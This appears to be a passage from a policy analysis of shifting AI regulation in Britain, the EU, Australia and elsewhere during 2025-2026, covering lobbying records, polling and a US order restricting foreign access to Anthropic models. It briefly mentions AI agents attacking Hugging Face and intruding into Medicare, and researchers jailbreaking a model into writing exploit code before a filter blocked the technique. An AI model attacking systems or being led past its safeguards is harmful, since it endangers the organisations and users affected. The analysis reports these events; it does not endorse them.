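The summits changed direction when the host changed, which is a different kind of turnover. A rotating presidency does not always have this effect. The G20 presidency also changes every year, but Turobov found the same cooperative language on AI under democracies, monarchies and authoritarian governments. The G20 texts were broad enough for any host to accept, whereas the Bletchley summit had a narrow subject that would stay on the agenda only if the next host wanted it.

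Burnham's arrival is a less clear example of a new leader changing policy than it first appears. Shortly before Burnham took office, Manthorpe's *Andy Burnham's AI Question* reported that AI was "not a priority" for his team, which thought the government was already getting much of it right and mainly wanted AI to improve public services and spread growth beyond London. Manthorpe wondered whether this position would survive "an AI shock". Within weeks, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and by November Burnham was warning about loss of control.

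Albanese, who had been in power all along, announced duties for frontier companies in the same month. This suggests that Keir Starmer would also have had to respond to the summer's incidents, although he might not have made AI safety the main aim of Britain's G20 presidency.

### American pressure on foreign rules

Soon after taking office in January 2025, Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, replaced it with one about American dominance, and described EU fines on technology companies as "a form of taxation". In Paris, Vance called for an international approach that would foster AI "rather than strangle it".

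Britain's delay fits this explanation best, because in January ministers still planned to legislate, and by February they had reportedly put the bill off. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* links the delay, and Britain's refusal to sign the Paris statement, to hopes of avoiding American tariffs. In a RUSI commentary, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet instead read the refusal as a sign that Britain might defend what it had started at Bletchley. But a year later in New Delhi, Britain signed a weaker text that Washington supported, which counts against their reading.

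The evidence for American pressure comes mainly from unnamed Labour sources who spoke to the Guardian. On the record, the technology department told the paper in March 2025 that it still intended to legislate and would launch a consultation "in due course". A year later, it had not launched one.

The explanation fits the EU much less well, because the Commission left the general-purpose AI rules alone even though they mostly affect American companies. The Trump administration reserved its fiercest attacks for EU laws on online platforms and digital markets, according to Stieffatre's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*. American hostility was also as strong in July 2025, when the Commission refused a pause, as in November, when it proposed a delay.

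South Korea put its law into effect a year into Trump's term, and Australia returned to binding rules while he was still president, so allies could regulate despite his opposition. South Korea may have set a high threshold and small fines partly to avoid a quarrel with Washington, but those choices would also suit a government that wants to build its own AI industry.

### The competition for investment

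France was competing for investment well before Trump's election. Whitfield notes that by 2024 it had raised €15 billion in foreign investment and agreed a €4 billion partnership with Microsoft in its effort to make Paris an AI capital. Campos and Touzet list much larger sums announced shortly before the Paris summit, with $500 billion for OpenAI's Stargate project and $137 billion from the Bank of China. A host that wanted a share of this money had an obvious reason to talk about opportunity.

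Fear of falling behind had a similar effect, even when it rested on poor figures. CEPA writes that 20% of EU businesses used AI in 2025 and puts the American share closer to 80%. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports only about 22% for American firms, based on a Census Bureau survey. The two American figures probably measure different things, but the real gap may be far smaller than the one politicians worried about.

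Companies supplied some of the numbers. Jackson cites a Microsoft report that found a five-year delay in adopting AI could cost Britain more than £150 billion. Kyle's bill would have required a handful of developers to submit models for testing, and nobody has shown that this would have delayed adoption by close to five years.

### What the lobbying records show

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl calculated from organisations' declarations in the EU's lobbying register that the digital industry's annual lobbying spending rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025. Meta spent the most, at about €10 million.

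Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* gives an estimate of 890 full-time technology lobbyists in Brussels, up from 699 in 2023. Companies reported 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with members of Parliament between January and June 2025. AI was the most common subject, according to campaign groups' findings in MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025).

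These totals do not show that the lobbying worked. Spending also rose between 2021 and 2023, when legislators made the AI Act stricter by adding rules for general-purpose models. It is more useful to compare what companies asked for with what they got, as Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl did for the Commission's proposal:

- DigitalEurope, a trade association that includes the largest American technology companies, wanted the high-risk rules to start at least 12 months after the technical standards came out. The Commission proposed a gap of 12 months for products and six for stand-alone systems, with final deadlines in case the standards were late.
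- DigitalEurope also wanted to abolish the registration of AI systems. The Commission proposed to end it for systems that providers had themselves judged not to be high-risk, but Parliament and the Council kept a simpler form of registration.
- Google wanted developers of any AI system or general-purpose model to be able to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect bias. The Commission proposed to allow this for all AI systems, where the AI Act had allowed it only for high-risk ones.
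- Meta wanted to pause the whole AI Act, and it did not get this.

Companies therefore got much of what they wanted from the Commission and somewhat less from the legislators. The match suggests that companies influenced the outcome, but the two groups oppose the omnibus, so they had a strong reason to pick the closest parallels. Officials could also have decided on their own that companies needed standards before they could comply.

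Lobbyists may also have reached the Commission through national governments. Germany proposed limits on people's right to see the data companies hold about them, and Google had asked the German government for a similar exemption in August 2025. Although this concerned privacy law rather than the AI Act, it means that a request from the German or French government may not be independent of the industry.

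Meta also paid more attention to the far right. It met with far-right members of Parliament once during the previous term and 38 times in the new one by January 2026. Those members helped pass the delay, but it would have passed easily without them.

Nobody can make the same calculation for Britain, because its statutory register covers only consultants who lobby for clients, not companies' own staff, and does not record budgets. If AI companies persuaded ministers to drop Kyle's bill, the public record would show little of it.

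### What voters wanted

There is no sign that voters asked for weaker rules. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed about 3,500 people across Britain in late 2024. When asked what would make them more comfortable with AI, 72% chose laws and regulation, up from 62% two years earlier. 88% also thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm.

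A YouGov poll in January 2025 covered a proposal closer to Kyle's bill. Of more than 2,000 British adults, 87% said they would support a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. ControlAI, which campaigns for strict limits on powerful AI, paid for the poll, and few people would oppose requiring proof that something is safe. The result is better evidence that the bill would have met little public resistance than that people were demanding it.

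In spring 2024, about 26,000 people across all EU countries answered the European Commission's Eurobarometer survey on AI at work. More than 60% viewed it positively, but 84% also agreed that it needed careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency. This suggests that Europeans saw no conflict between using AI and regulating it. The survey took place 18 months before the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, which cover hiring software, so it did not measure opinion of the delay.

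None of these questions asked people to choose between AI rules and jobs or investment, or to say how much AI mattered to them compared with prices or health care. A large majority can support a law without it affecting how they vote, so ministers could shelve AI legislation with little risk of losing votes. This probably changed in Australia in 2026, when OpenAI's intrusion into Medicare gave voters a concrete reason to care.

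### Washington cuts off access

In June 2026 the United States influenced European debate in another way. Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Three days later the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using them, DW reports, citing the risk of "jailbreaking", which means using clever prompts to get round a model's safeguards.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says much weaker models could write the same code. It trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, and the government lifted the order on 30 June. Anthropic also promised American agencies more early access to its models.

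An administration that objected to other countries' AI rules had thus withdrawn a commercial model over a safety concern, without a law written for the purpose. *Fable 5, Mythos 5*, a note from the French advisory council Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, points out that the order also kept the models from Chinese developers, who might have used the models' answers to train rival systems. Europeans may therefore not have been the order's main target.

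Nolan (2026) wrote in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that Washington had in effect used a "kill switch" for the first time. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) described a risk that foreign governments and companies would conclude they should not build their future on American AI.

*'Wake-up call'* (Rennolds, 2026) collects reactions from seven politicians in France, Britain and the Netherlands. All seven treated the order as a problem of dependence on foreign technology, and four called for investing more in European AI or developing it faster. None asked for stricter safety rules, and Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, complained that Britain had emphasised "safety not opportunity" and had "built the brake".

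Governments reacted similarly. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said emergency measures must not discriminate against partners and called for stronger technological sovereignty, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, said access to AI was essential to national security and sovereignty, according to Antena 3's *După blocarea Mythos, Anthropic a oprit accesul la un nou model AI*.

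Researchers quoted by The Decoder disagreed about what Europe should do. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wanted an "Airbus moment", a joint European investment in models and chips. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not build competitors to these models and should instead secure access through contracts tied to data centre investments and backed by credible trade threats. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen doubted that Europe had the necessary data centres or electricity, and said Mistral had "fallen far behind".

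Röttger's proposal would help safety policy more than a European industry would, because a government that can insist on access for its businesses could also insist on access for its testers. The Australian parliamentary committee's October proposal on early access followed similar reasoning. A European industry would give governments a domestic developer to supervise, but also one more company they would not want to burden.

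The order came too late to cause the EU's delay. Negotiators had agreed the omnibus in May, and Parliament gave its final approval four days after Anthropic cut off its customers. Nor did the order cause the return to AI safety in Britain and Australia, which followed the incidents involving AI agents. Its lasting effect was to make access to American models a political issue. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the settlement between the company and the administration as a fragile truce. By September, Britain's institute was again getting models only after American officials had tested them.

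### How much did the thin consensus matter?

Governments could change course easily because their original promises were weak. France broke no law when it left the Seoul commitments off its programme, and neither did Britain when it failed to publish a bill. South Korea's Act and the EU's rules for general-purpose models were harder to drop because they were already law.

But legal force did not always protect a goal. The EU's high-risk rules were also law, but legislators postponed them because most companies did not yet have to comply. Some voluntary work continued without difficulty, including that of the testing institutes, which had budgets and staff. A duty or programme that was already operating was safer than one that had not yet started, whether or not it was binding.

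A thin consensus also cannot explain the timing or direction of governments' shifts. The same weak promises would have allowed France to hold a summit devoted to risk thresholds. Macron chose not to because he hoped to attract investment, and no obligation prevented him.

### Which explanation fits which case

| Case | Best explanation | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The Paris summit | Competition for investment; weak promises made the change easy | Whether firmer promises at Seoul would have held France to the subject |
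| Britain's missing bill | Worry about investment, and American pressure from early 2025 | How much each contributed |
| The EU's delay | The drive for competitiveness, combined with late standards | How far companies shaped what governments asked for |
| The New Delhi summit | India's economic aims; weak promises | Whether a stronger text would have cost American support |
| Canada's lapsed bill | A new leader with other priorities | Whether the bill would have passed under Trudeau |
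| South Korea's law | None: the law survived a change of president | Why the government enforces it so lightly |
| Australia's shelved guardrails | Hopes of economic growth | What role lobbying played |
| Britain and Australia in late 2026 | None: mainly the incidents involving AI agents | How much depended on Burnham himself |

In Britain, American pressure and worry about investment are almost impossible to separate as explanations, because the investors ministers wanted were mostly American companies and the US administration was defending those companies' interests. TechMarketView (2025) gave both reasons together and added that scrutiny of American firms could damage relations with Washington. Either one would have led ministers to do the same thing in the same month, so only the government's internal papers could show which mattered more.
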